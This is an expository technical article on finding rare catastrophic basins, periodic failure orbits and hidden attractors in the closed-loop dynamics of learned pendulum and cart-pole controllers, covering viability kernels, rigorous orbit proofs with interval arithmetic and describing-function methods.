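# Finding rare catastrophic basins in the closed-loop dynamics of learned controllers

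## Closed loops, attractors and catastrophic basins

A learned controller, or policy, is a function from what a machine observes to what it does next, with parameters set by training instead of derived by an engineer. Researchers have trained policies to balance pendulums, walk on legs, drive cars and handle objects. They usually judge a policy by its average score over many test runs, which can be high even when a small set of starting conditions leads to a fall or to a motion that never reaches the goal. Dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies where moving things end up, has precise terms for such sets, and rare-event statistics provides methods for estimating probabilities too small to find by plain counting. Both are useful mainly when applied to the policy together with the machine and its surroundings, because whether an action is safe depends on its effect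 on them.

### The loop as one system

In discrete time, the policy and the thing it steers obey a single equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t, which for a pendulum means its angle and angular speed. The policy is π, and π(x(t)) is the action it gives in that state, such as a motor torque. The function f is the physics, or the simulator, that turns a state and an action into the next state. The disturbance w(t) is any outside influence, such as a gust, a sensor error or a bump in the ground. If the policy draws its actions at random, w also includes the random draw. With w fixed at zero, each state determines the next. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) treats a trained policy and its environment this way. A rollout is one run of this closed loop from a chosen starting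 state.

The equation holds only if x contains everything the next step depends on, and it is easy to leave something out. In *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System*, Abbasciano, Endrész and colleagues (2026) studied a rotary pendulum, which is a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm. Its digital controller acts on slightly old measurements, so the current angles and speeds do not fully determine what the system does next. The state must also include the system's recent history, which in continuous time has infinitely many dimensions.

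### A pendulum with a weak motor

Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, writes the motion of a simple pendulum as

ml²θ̈ + bθ̇ + mgl sin θ = u, with |u| ≤ u_max

where θ is the angle from the hanging position, m the mass, l the length, g gravity, b the friction and u the motor torque. The problem becomes interesting when u_max is smaller than mgl, the torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The motor is then too weak to lift the pendulum straight up and has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The energy is E = ½ml²θ̇² − mgl cos θ, and it equals mgl when the pendulum stands still at the top. A well-known hand-designed rule pushes with the motion while E is below mgl and against the motion while E is above it. A separate balancing controller takes over near the top.

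Suppose a trained policy reproduces all this with one flaw. It pushes with the motion at full torque whenever E exceeds 3mgl, a level that hardly ever came up in training.

An equilibrium is a state that the loop maps to itself. This loop has two, hanging at rest and standing at rest. The hanging one is unstable, since the slightest nudge sets off the pumping. The upright one is stable because nearby trajectories converge to it. A set of states with that property is an attractor.

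Above 3mgl, the motor adds energy on every turn until friction removes as much per turn as the motor supplies. The speed, averaged around the circle, is then u_max/b, and if friction is light the pendulum keeps rotating at that average speed forever. This motion is a limit cycle, a closed orbit that attracts nearby trajectories, and the controlled pendulum has one for each direction of rotation.

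The basin of attraction of an attractor is the set of all starts whose trajectories end there. Engineers call the basin of the desired state its region of attraction. In the example, starts with E below 3mgl lead to the upright state, except for the hanging equilibrium itself, and starts with E above 3mgl lead to the circling. The basin boundary is the curve E = 3mgl. Two starts on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close and still end in different behaviours. The transient is the part of a trajectory before it settles, here the back-and-forth swings.

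An attractor can also be chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a definition based on Lyapunov exponents, which are long-run rates of stretching. The largest exponent is the average exponential rate at which two neighbouring trajectories separate, and the sum of all the exponents is the rate at which a small volume of states grows. If the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, neighbouring trajectories separate but stay within a bounded region, which is a chaotic attractor. A balancing pendulum can also have a chaotic attractor. Abbasciano and colleagues' pendulum never came to rest at the top, because its digital controller rounded measurements and commands to whole steps. It moved irregularly in a tiny region around the top, both in simulation and on the laboratory rig.

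That wandering would not count as a failure. Young and Pugeault found the same thing on a larger scale when they trained policies with three well-known learning algorithms on seven simulated tasks. Policies from one of the algorithms, Dreamer V3, moved chaotically while balancing a pole on a cart, but stayed where the reward was high. Chaos makes the long-run path unpredictable but does not determine whether it is acceptable.

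### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is an absorbing event, which the system can enter but not leave. For example, a run ends when a walking robot falls.

Nothing breaks when a controller settles into a stable wrong behaviour, so the circling pendulum carries on indefinitely and never stands up. Cyranka, Church and Lessard proved in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) that some pendulum controllers have periodic orbits away from the goal. In a pretrained policy for a simulated lunar lander, Nasir and Zenati found two dense streams of trajectories that looped instead of landing.

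Escape from the permitted region is harder to detect, because the system may come back. *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a model of the Earth's carbon cycle. Some trajectories pass through a state with almost no carbon on land, a desert planet, and later return to a healthy attractor. A test that checks only where trajectories end would count all of these as safe, though no civilisation would survive the desert state. The paper therefore measures survivability, the share of starting states from which the system stays in the permitted region until time t.

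The last case is a long transient that eventually recovers. In *Automatic Control Software Synthesis for Quantized Discrete Time Hybrid Systems*, Alimghuzin, Mari and colleagues (2012) generated pendulum controllers guaranteed to reach the goal from every start the controller covers, but the number of steps only has to be finite. Tedrake notes that the number of swings a pendulum needs depends on the start and the torque limit. With a weak motor, it may swing back and forth many times before it stands.

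Only the stable wrong behaviour automatically has a basin in the strict sense, because only it ends at an attractor. Adding an artificial sink state gives a fall a basin too. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) moves a failed system to such a state at once and keeps it there forever, so the starts that lead to a fall form the sink's basin. Escape does not fit the strict definition, because a start can lie in the basin of the good attractor and still cross the forbidden line on the way there.

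The wider term "catastrophic basin" covers any set of starting states from which the loop ends in, or cannot leave, an unacceptable condition. Falls and endless circling both qualify. An escape qualifies when the crossing itself does the damage, which effectively ends the run. A slow recovery qualifies only if it misses a deadline set by the task, because missing the deadline is itself an absorbing event. Dynamicists already use "basin" in a similarly broad way. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several possible outcomes, includes systems that have no attractor, where each "basin" is the set of starting states that leave through one particular exit.

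A long transient and a trap can look identical in practice, because every test stops at some point. To tell them apart, Nasir and Zenati restart the loop from the places where trajectories pile up and count how many restarts reach the goal. In a maze with a U-shaped trap, the density of trajectories at unintended gathering places was 1.23 times the density at the goal. When they weighted each place by the share of restarts that stayed stuck, the ratio fell to 0.07, so most of the apparent traps were places that trajectories only pass through. For the lunar lander, the ratio was 3.90 with or without the weighting. The restarts also have a time limit, so a slow enough recovery would still register as a trap.

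### Rare under which distribution?

If the disturbance w is zero and the policy is deterministic, each starting state either always fails or never fails, so a probability of failure arises only when something is random. If the starting state is drawn from a probability distribution μ, and F is the set of starting states that fail, the probability of failure is μ(F), the probability that the starting state lies in F. If the disturbances are also random, the probability of failure is averaged over them too. The joint distribution over starting states and disturbances is the reference distribution, and whether failure is rare depends on both F and this distribution.

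The standard pendulum benchmark shows how much a basin's probability can depend on the choice of starting distribution. In Gymnasium's *Pendulum*, part of a widely used library of test environments, a run starts at a random angle with a speed between −1 and 1 and stops after 200 steps, though speeds can reach 8 in either direction. If a failure basin lies entirely at higher speeds and no trajectory from those starts ever enters it, its probability is exactly zero, however much of the state space it fills. If the starting speeds are instead drawn uniformly from the full range, seven eighths of them fall outside the benchmark's starting range, so the same basin may be a common outcome. Both probabilities are correct for their starting distributions, but the zero is no reassurance for somebody who plans to put the pendulum where people can knock it.

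Chaotic loops can make a deterministic system look random. Young and Pugeault ran a walking policy in a simulator and changed the torso's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated after about 50 steps and ended with noticeably different total rewards. The policy and simulator were both deterministic, so the difference came entirely from the starting angle. An engineer who cannot set the angle that precisely has to describe the outcome with a probability and specify the distribution of starting angles.

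When disturbances persist, the probability of failure also depends on the length of the run. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) models rough ground by drawing a new slope at each step from a Gaussian distribution. For any spread above zero, the probability that the walker falls tends to one over time. A fall probability is therefore useful only when given for a stated number of steps. If the chance of a fall were one in ten thousand at every step, it would be about 1% over a hundred steps and 63% over ten thousand. An alternative is to report the average time until the first fall, as *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) does for learned walking policies, though that average depends on the disturbances the analyst chose.

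### Failures that no controller could avoid

Some starting states lead to failure under every policy. Suppose the pendulum starts near upright, u_max is a quarter of mgl, and a tilt of 30 degrees from upright counts as failure. Every controller fails from rest at 20 degrees, because the motor can hold the pendulum still against gravity only up to about 14.5 degrees. From rest at 5 degrees, the motor can push the pendulum back, so if a policy fails from there, the failure was avoidable.

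Viability theory generalizes this distinction. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action avoids failure for all time. From any state outside the kernel, failure comes within a finite time whatever the controller does. The set F of starting states that fail under a particular policy therefore includes everything outside the kernel, and only a change to the machine or the task can reduce that part. F may also include states inside the kernel, which a better policy could remove.

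*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) analyzes a simple model of running, a mass bouncing on a springy leg. The state is a single number, the fraction of the total energy that is gravitational potential energy at the top of each hop. The action is the angle at which the leg lands. The runner fails if its body hits the ground or it reverses direction. With a fixed landing angle, stable running is possible only for a narrow range of angles, and the basins of attraction are small. Choosing a new angle at each hop lets the runner avoid failure from far more states.

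To find the viable state-action pairs, Heim and Spröwitz laid an 800-by-800 grid over all pairs and discarded those that fail immediately. They then discarded every pair that leads to a state with no surviving action, and repeated this until nothing changed. The pairs that survive are viable. A policy avoids failure from every viable state only if it always picks from these pairs. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call a non-viable pair at a viable state critical, because failure was still avoidable from that state but the action makes it unavoidable.

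The size of the kernel is a poor measure of how easily a policy makes that mistake. When Heim and Spröwitz replaced the leg's straight spring with a jointed, nonlinear one, the viable states stayed the same but the set of viable pairs grew by 36%. The largest error in landing angle that some policy could survive rose from 10.75 to 20 degrees.

Massiani and colleagues proved that a large enough finite penalty for failure always makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever it is avoidable. The theorem covers exactly optimal controllers, so it may not hold for a trained network, which only approximates one.

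### Locating, measuring and proving

Methods for dealing with catastrophic basins serve three purposes. Locating means finding a start, or a region of starts, that fails. Measuring means estimating the probability of failure under the reference distribution. Proving means showing that no start in a stated set fails, under stated assumptions about f and w.

Finding a failure does not show how large its basin is. Cyranka, Church and Lessard proved that their pendulum orbits exist, but that does not establish whether an orbit's basin fills a third of the state space or a tiny fraction of it. When a search steers towards failures, the share of failures among its rollouts can be misleading if taken as an estimate of basin size, because it depends on the steering.

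Measurement, by contrast, can miss rare failures. If the probability of failure is one in ten thousand, then ten thousand random rollouts will contain no failure about 37% of the time, and the tester learns nothing about where the failures are. Finding no failures in a sample also doesn't prove that none exist. Nasir and Zenati examined a trained policy for Gymnasium's pendulum and found no rival attractor in their samples. They then derived a formal bound for the region around the goal. Within that region, two neighbouring trajectories can separate over 20 steps by a factor of at most e^(0.7158 × 20), or about 1.6 million. The bound therefore guarantees a final separation under 0.05 only if the initial disturbance is below about 0.00000003. The figure of 0.7158 is the largest value computed on a grid, so even this guarantee holds only if the grid missed no larger value.

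A viability kernel computed on a grid of finite resolution can label unsafe states as safe, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025). The method proposed there instead overestimates the set of doomed states at every resolution, so any state it clears is safe. But a state it flags may also be safe, so a failed safety proof does not locate a failure.

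A complete proof would establish that the probability of failure is zero for every distribution confined to the set it covers, but only for the f and the range of w that it assumes. No such proof over unlimited time can exist for a walker on ground with Gaussian slopes, because the walker is certain to fall eventually. The useful quantity in that case is the expected time before it falls.

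## Failure orbits found in trained controllers

Cyranka, Church and Lessard found their pendulum orbits by searching directly for disastrous starts in controllers with good average scores. They worked on two standard tasks. One is Gymnasium's pendulum. With θ now measured from upright and ω for the angular speed, its equation is

θ̈ = 15 sin θ + 3u, with |u| ≤ 2

The motor can add an acceleration of at most 6, while gravity contributes 15 when the pendulum is horizontal, so the controller has to swing the pendulum up. The reward at each step is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²). The return is the sum of these rewards over a 200-step run, and the best possible return is zero. In the other task, cart-pole swing-up, a cart slides along a track to swing up a pole and balance it. The reward at each step is cos θ, and a run lasts 500 steps unless the cart leaves the track.

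For each task they trained a deep network with TD3, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and then made simpler copies of it. Some copies were small networks, with 10 neurons for the pendulum and 25 for the cart-pole. Others were short algebraic formulas found by symbolic regression, an automated search for an expression that fits data. Some copies performed poorly after fitting alone (one pendulum formula had an average return of −1,061), so they tuned the copies to raise their average return. They also tested a pendulum formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published in 2021. Such formulas are more likely than a deep network to be used on real machines because people can read them.

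The search looked for two kinds of trajectory. A persistent solution is a run of N steps that stays more than a distance ε from the desired state, though it may still recover after step N. A persistent periodic orbit is an endless trajectory that repeats after a fixed number of steps and never comes within ε of the desired state.

### Searching for the worst start

The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm. It draws a batch of starting states from a normal distribution, runs the closed loop from each, and keeps the starts with the highest total penalty. It then moves and reshapes the distribution around those starts and draws again. For the pendulum, the penalty is the negative of the reward. On the cart-pole, this penalty would miss runs in which the cart balances its pole while speeding away along the track. Cyranka, Church and Lessard therefore added half the squared speeds of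 cart and pole to the penalty and switched off the rule that ends a run at the edge of the track.

A high-penalty run may pass close to a periodic orbit. The program takes a suitable stretch of the run and applies Newton's method, which adjusts all the states in the stretch together so that each leads to the next and the last leads back to the first. If the method converges, the program tries to prove that a true orbit exists nearby. If the program finds no orbit, it certifies the run itself by computing guaranteed bounds on the state at every step.

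### Proving that an orbit exists

A proof is necessary because computers round numbers, so a simulated loop that seems to close might only nearly close. For an orbit of m steps, let X be the list of all m states, and let G(X) be the list of mismatches between each state and the one the simulator computes from its predecessor. The first state's predecessor is the last state. For a pendulum that turns over, the angle computed from the last state must differ from the first angle by 2π. X is then an orbit exactly when G(X) = 0.

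Newton's method supplies a candidate X̄ for which G is almost zero. The proof uses the map

T(X) = X − A·G(X)

where A is an approximate inverse of the matrix of derivatives of G at X̄. T leaves X unchanged exactly when X is an orbit. Suppose that T moves X̄ by at most Y, and that within a radius r* of X̄ it shrinks the distance between any two points by a factor of q or less, with q below 1. Applying T repeatedly then moves the candidate by at most Y, then qY, then q²Y, and so on, which adds up to at most Y/(1 − q). If this total is no larger than r*, the sequence never leaves the ball where the shrinking holds, and it converges to a point that T leaves unchanged. That point is a true orbit, and it is the only one in the ball. In the proof, q is the sum of two bounds, one on the error in A and one on how much the derivatives of G vary across the ball.

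Interval arithmetic keeps rounding errors from invalidating the computed bounds on Y and q. It stores each number as a pair of endpoints and always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up. *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics* (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025) works through the example of the map x → 3.2x(1 − x), which has a cycle of two points, starting from the rough guess 0.51 and 0.79. The bounds prove that a true cycle lies within 1/64 of the guess, and a more accurate guess reduces the error to about 10⁻¹².

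Controllers complicate the argument in two ways. First, it requires G to be smooth, but torque limits and many networks have kinks. Cyranka, Church and Lessard's code stops with an error whenever an interval contains a kink, so a completed calculation also proves smoothness. Second, a motion that repeats in continuous time need not repeat after a whole number of simulator steps. When a proof fails at a fixed time step, the program treats the step size as another unknown, and may prove that an orbit exists for a simulator with a slightly different step size.

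The theorem proves that an orbit exists but not that it is stable, even though Cyranka, Church and Lessard describe all their proved orbits as stable. Alonso Mozo and colleagues used the same kind of proof on more than 8,000 cycles, most of them unstable. They check stability separately by multiplying the derivative matrices around the orbit and testing whether every eigenvalue of the product has magnitude below 1. For a 38-step pendulum orbit, that means multiplying 38 two-by-two matrices. Cyranka, Church and Lessard argue instead that a search based on forward simulation finds only stable motions. This is plausible for most of their orbits, and their simulations show runs settling into rotation. But one of their figures shows a run that lingers near an unstable orbit before it recovers, so the search can also lead to unstable orbits.

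### Orbits and traps at the training settings

The table gives the average pendulum return over 100 runs for two methods of simulating the motion, explicit and semi-implicit Euler, and two time steps.

| Controller | Semi-implicit, 0.05 s (training) | Explicit, 0.05 s | Semi-implicit, 0.025 s | Explicit, 0.025 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −298 | −278 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | −311 | −290 |
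| Landajuela formula | −150 | −703 | −318 | −994 |
| Formula tuned by CMA-ES | −165 | −659 | −331 | −1,020 |
| Formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 | −910 |

Only the gradient-tuned formula in the last row has orbits proved at exactly the training settings. In each of its five orbits, the pendulum turns over endlessly, once every 35 to 38 steps, and every step incurs a penalty of at least 0.18. Cyranka, Church and Lessard conclude from their experiments that average return does not correlate with the presence of such orbits. In this case the returns did give some warning, because this formula had the worst average of the five controllers at the training settings and the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 183 against 86 for the deep network.

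The worst pendulum return in the study is −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, for a formula at the training settings. The search had found the state where the pendulum hangs still, with θ = π and ω = 0. Both tuned formulas in the table output zero torque there, so the pendulum stays at rest and the reward is −π² at each step, which adds up to −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps.

Whether that matters depends on its stability. Close to hanging, at a small displacement φ, the CMA-ES-tuned formula gives approximately

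u ≈ 2.1φ̇ − 8.6φ

Because the coefficient on the speed is positive, the motor pushes with the motion, and the swings grow by about 15% per step in the training simulator. The same calculation gives 17% for the gradient-tuned formula. The hanging state is therefore unstable under both formulas, and its basin has no area. Results in the study's appendix support this. Under the CMA-ES-tuned formula, starts that match the hanging state to five decimal places reach the top within 11 seconds. Starting ten times closer delays the escape by only about 17 steps, so in practice any sensor noise would end the hanging.

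A less extreme return in the same appendix, about −7,483, belongs to a trap with real area. Under two of the simplest formulas, starts near θ = 2.73 had still not recovered after 1,000 steps at the training settings. One of these formulas is

u = −(1.074ω cos θ + 3.064 sin θ)/0.482

At θ = 2.73 and zero speed, the formula gives a torque of about −2.5, which the limit cuts to −2. The motor then adds −6 to the acceleration and gravity adds +6, so the pendulum stays where it is. The motor is pushing the pendulum towards the top, but can hold it only 24 degrees from hanging. Small swings around this angle do not bring the formula's torque back inside the limit, and the simulated pendulum has no friction, so the swings continue indefinitely.

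A linear estimate gives one trapped region on each side of the hanging position, with swings of up to about 0.057 radians and speeds of up to 0.21 radians per second. Together the two regions cover about 0.6% of the benchmark's usual starting states, so a test of 100 random runs would miss both about 55% of the time. The starting states the search found lie near the edges of these regions. Without friction the rocking never settles, so the trap is not an attractor, but it is a catastrophic basin in the wider sense. With a little friction the pendulum would come to rest at the angle it rocks around, and the trap would also be an attractor.

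The search found no stable orbit and no especially long persistent solution for the deep network on the pendulum. The deep network's worst return over 1,000 steps was −426 at the training settings, compared with −927 for the small network. A search that finds no failures does not guarantee that none exist, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A guarantee would need a certified region of attraction. Even for a controller with a single neuron, deciding stability is in general NP-hard, according to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025).

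### Orbits that depend on the simulator

A simulator advances the motion in small time steps. The explicit Euler method computes the new angle from the old speed, while the semi-implicit method updates the speed first and computes the new angle from that. For an uncontrolled pendulum swinging gently about hanging, each explicit step of length h multiplies the energy by 1 + 15h². At h = 0.05 that is 3.75% per step, enough to double the energy about once a second. Semi-implicit steps do not add energy steadily like this. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of walking robots, also lists the integrator and step size among the causes of the gap between simulated and real behaviour.

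The table's returns at a time step of 0.025 seconds have to be halved before they can be compared with those at the training step, because halving the time step doubles the number of rewards in the sum. After this correction, the deep network's return of −298 becomes −149, the same as at the training step. The formulas' returns also barely change under the semi-implicit method, with that of Landajuela and colleagues' formula going from −150 to −159. Nearly all of the drop in average returns comes from the explicit method, under which the same formula's return falls to −703 at the training step and to −497, after correction, at half that step.

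Cyranka, Church and Lessard derived ten pendulum formulas of varying complexity and proved orbits for all ten under the explicit method, at or near the training time step. Only the gradient-tuned formula described above also has proved orbits under the semi-implicit method. Some of the explicit-method orbits may exist only because the simulator adds energy. For one of the more complex formulas, they proved orbits at steps of 0.05 and about 0.025 seconds, but at 0.0125 seconds the appendix lists only runs that recover within about seven seconds. The energy error is much smaller at that step, so those orbits were probably artefacts of coarse simulation.

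With Landajuela and colleagues' formula, by contrast, the failure orbit appears to belong to the equations of motion, and the coarse training simulator hid it. At the training settings, all 100 simulated starts from rest reached the top. At half the training step, some settled into endless rotation, and at steps of 0.01 seconds and below there is a proof of an orbit under both the explicit and semi-implicit methods. The time per turn, calculated as the number of steps times the step size, rises from 1.4 seconds at the coarsest step to 1.84 at the finest under the explicit method, and falls from 2.02 to 1.87 under the semi-implicit method. Both methods seem to be converging on the same orbit, at about 1.85 seconds per turn.

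The equations in this case include a speed cap of 8 that exists only in the code. One of the proved orbits starts at exactly that speed, and an energy calculation from the finest-step orbits gives a peak speed of about 8.1 without the cap. The cap removes a little energy on each turn, so the orbit might change or disappear on a real pendulum. The policy also chooses a new action at every step, so halving the step size both makes the simulation more accurate and makes the controller react twice as often. These experiments do not separate the two effects.

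### Runaway carts and a mild wobble

The cart-pole controllers were trained using the explicit integration method with steps of 0.01 seconds. At those settings, the deep network averaged 383 out of 500, the small network 333 and a formula 334. Under the semi-implicit method, the deep network still averaged 381, but the small network fell to 273 and the formula to 220.

The next table gives the worst result the search found in each case, over 2,000 steps and with the speed penalty included. Higher values are better.

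| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 s (training) | Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | Explicit, 0.005 s | Semi-implicit, 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | −29,878 | −41,447 | −8,694 | −11,204 |
| Small network | −521 | −2,684,697 | −2,344 | −798,442 |
| Deep network | 227 | 307 | −1,182 | −396,075 |

The reward cannot fall below −2,000 over 2,000 steps, so the very large losses come from speed. A loss of 396,075 corresponds to a combined cart and pole speed of about 20 in the simulator's units, averaged over the run. A real cart would have left its track long before then, and leaving the track is an absorbing failure. Certified runs confirm that the formula has such runaways at the training settings, with penalties of up to about 26,700. (The value in the main text's theorem is ten times the one in the appendix.) Many of the listed starting states lie at a corner of the box that the search covered,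 so worse ones may lie outside it.

The deep network's collapse appears only when both the step size and the integrator change. With the training integrator at half the step size, its worst result is −1,182. Neither result has been proved, because the wrapping effect makes the bounds from interval arithmetic too wide. Interval arithmetic encloses the possible states in a box with sides parallel to the axes. If a step of the motion turns that box by 45 degrees, the new upright box must be √2 times as wide to enclose it. After eight such turns, the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times too wide. The deep network makes this much worse because its two hidden layers have 400 and 300 neurons, and each neuron adds up hundreds of intervals as if all their errors could take their worst values together. Over 2,000 steps, the bounds become too wide to be useful. Higher precision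 helps to a point. Certifying one 1,000-step run of a simple pendulum formula took 163 binary digits, about three times the usual 53.

Proofs of periodic orbits largely avoid this problem because they treat every state on the orbit as a separate unknown. The simulator's map then acts once on each state instead of dozens of times in a row, so errors do not build up. Cyranka, Church and Lessard used this method to prove that four orbits exist for the deep cart-pole network. They believe these were the first such proofs for a deep network controller. The proofs let the time step vary, so the orbits nearest the training step of 0.01 seconds exist at about 0.0098 seconds.

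These orbits are mild, with the pole rocking within 3.5 degrees of upright about once every 0.7 seconds and the reward averaging about 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. The orbits count as persistent only because ε is as small as 0.036. Neither a periodic orbit nor the chaotic balancing that Young and Pugeault observed is a failure in itself. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) found that trained policies with memory settled into stable cycles as part of normal successful behaviour, on tasks from mazes to video games. A search that flags every orbit away from a target point would also flag those cycles.

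### Does a larger controller fail less?

Cyranka, Church and Lessard conjecture that robustness grows with the number of parameters, though one sentence in their introduction mistakenly states the reverse. The average returns support the conjecture. On both tasks, the deep network, with over 100,000 parameters, was the most robust when the simulator changed, and the small network usually ranked between it and the formulas.

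The worst cases do not follow that order. On the cart-pole under the semi-implicit method, the small network's worst run was far worse than the formula's, and at the halved step the deep network's worst run was also far worse than the formula's. Among three cart-pole formulas, the certified worst penalty at the training settings rose with complexity, from about 5,400 to 8,800 to 26,700.

The sample is also too small to isolate the effect of controller size. Each task has only one deep network, the best checkpoint from its training, which learned by acting in the simulator. The smaller controllers began as imitations of that network, so they differ from it in training as well as in size. Some of the formulas also divide by quantities that can become small. A fair test would train networks of many widths in the same way, several times each, and run the same search on all of them. Until then,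 the evidence supports only the narrower claim that distilling a deep network into a short formula can introduce failures that the original did not show.

### Later uses of the proof method

Cyranka, Church and Lessard planned to move on to higher-dimensional control tasks. Loh and Mireles James (2026) later applied the proof method to learned models of a system instead of learned controllers. In *Data-Driven Discovery and Rigorous Certification of Periodic Solutions in Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, they fit a small polynomial model to recorded data, find a periodic orbit in the model, and then prove that the original system has a true orbit nearby. One example is the Mackey–Glass equation, whose rate of change depends on its own past, so its state is a stretch of history, as it is for a controller that acts on old measurements. For this equation, they prove that a true orbit lies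 within 0.0006 of the model's orbit.

This suggests that when the full system is slow to simulate, one could search for failure orbits in a faster learned model and then prove the result in the original system. The proof still needs the original equations, which are not known exactly for a physical robot. Loh and Mireles James also caution that their certificates do not establish stability, and that a failed proof may only mean the bounds were too loose. In one series of experiments, the fitted models became unstable once the data came from more than about 24 sensors.

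## Hidden attractors and how they are located

The quickest way to look for unwanted attractors is to start from the equilibria, the states in which the loop stands still. An engineer solves for them, starts a simulation very close to each unstable one and waits for the transient to pass. Whatever the trajectory settles into is an attractor. Kuznetsov (2015), in *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models*, calls this the standard computational procedure. It worked for most of the oscillators studied early on, because trajectories that start near an unstable equilibrium reach those oscillations. In the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system, all three equilibria are unstable at the classical parameter values, and a trajectory that starts near any of them reaches the chaotic attractor.

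Leonov and Kuznetsov call the attractors that this procedure can find "self-excited". An attractor is self-excited if its basin contains points arbitrarily close to some equilibrium, and hidden if it does not. When a loop's only equilibrium is stable, every trajectory that starts near it returns to it, so the simulations show only recovery, even if trajectories that start farther away do not recover.

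The flawed weak-motor pendulum has two hidden attractors, one for each direction of circling. Its equilibria have energies of −mgl and mgl, while the circling basins begin at 3mgl. Trajectories that start near either equilibrium never reach that energy, so simulating from those points never reveals the circling, even though its basins are unbounded.

"Hidden" describes whether an attractor can be reached from near an equilibrium, and does not mean rare, small or harmful. In a system with no equilibria, every attractor is hidden by definition. As Kuznetsov points out, the basin can be the whole state space, in which case every starting state leads to the attractor. A walking robot's normal gait is a hidden attractor if the robot's only equilibrium is a stable standing pose. A stable equilibrium is never hidden, because its basin includes all the states close to it, but it can still be rare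 and harmful.

A coarse simulation can miss a hidden attractor even from a well-chosen starting point. Kuznetsov describes a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronises an oscillator with a reference signal. In the simulation program Simulink, the circuit locks on to the signal under the default solver settings, but never locks from the same starting point when the relative error tolerance is 0.001 or less. The hidden attractor is a stable oscillation very close to an unstable one, and large time steps can jump over both.

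### Two conjectures about feedback loops

Engineers once hoped to rule out such oscillations by checking linear systems alone. The hope concerned loops with a single nonlinearity, in the form

ẋ = Px + qψ(σ), with σ = rᵀx

Here P is a constant matrix, q and r are constant vectors, and ψ is a function of the scalar σ, with ψ(0) = 0. A typical ψ is saturation, which leaves its input unchanged up to a limit and holds it at the limit beyond that.

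Replacing ψ(σ) with kσ, where k is a constant gain, makes the loop linear, so its eigenvalues determine whether it is stable. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that if the linear loop is stable for every k in some range, the nonlinear loop is globally stable whenever the ratio ψ(σ)/σ stays in that range. Kalman's 1957 version placed a stricter condition on ψ, requiring its slope to stay in that range too.

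Both conjectures are false. Kuznetsov lists counterexamples, beginning with one by Pliss in 1958, in which a single stable equilibrium coexists with a hidden oscillation. Some are in discrete time, where two state variables are enough to produce a counterexample. This matters for learned controllers because they nearly always act in discrete time steps.

### Predicting an oscillation and following it

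The usual method for locating a hidden attractor starts with a guess from the describing function, an old engineering approximation. Suppose that σ oscillates as a cos ωt. The output of ψ then contains the same frequency plus higher harmonics. If the linear part damps the harmonics, the nonlinearity acts roughly like a gain that depends on the amplitude:

k(a) = (1/πa) ∫ ψ(a cos τ) cos τ dτ, integrated from 0 to 2π

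For a saturation with slope 1 and limit L, this gives

k(a) = (2/π)[arcsin(L/a) + (L/a)√(1 − L²/a²)] for a ≥ L

The gain is 1 for small oscillations and falls towards zero as they grow, because the limit cuts off more and more of the signal.

An oscillation persists only if the linear loop with this gain neither amplifies nor damps it, so the matrix P + kqrᵀ must have a pair of eigenvalues ±iω. With W(s) = rᵀ(P − sI)⁻¹q, solving Im W(iω) = 0 gives the frequency ω, and k = −1/Re W(iω) gives the gain. The formula for k(a) then gives the amplitude a.

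This calculation also explains why the two conjectures seemed plausible. If the linear loop is stable at every gain in the range, none of those gains gives eigenvalues ±iω, so the describing function method predicts no oscillation. Yet the counterexamples oscillate. Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues (2017), in *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs*, warn that the method can also predict oscillations that do not exist.

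The remedy is continuation, which turns the approximate system into the real one in small steps. The family of systems is

ẋ = (P + kqrᵀ)x + εq(ψ(σ) − kσ)

At ε = 0 the system is linear and oscillates at frequency ω with any amplitude. At ε = 1 it is the original loop. Leonov and Kuznetsov proved that for small ε a stable oscillation exists near the predicted one, provided that an extra condition on the slope of the describing function holds. The analyst simulates the system at small ε until it settles, raises ε a little, and starts the next simulation from the final state of the last. If the attractor persists through every step up to ε = 1, the last simulation ends on an attractor of the original loop. The attractor may also vanish at a bifurcation (a parameter value where the set of attractors changes), in which case the procedure finds nothing.

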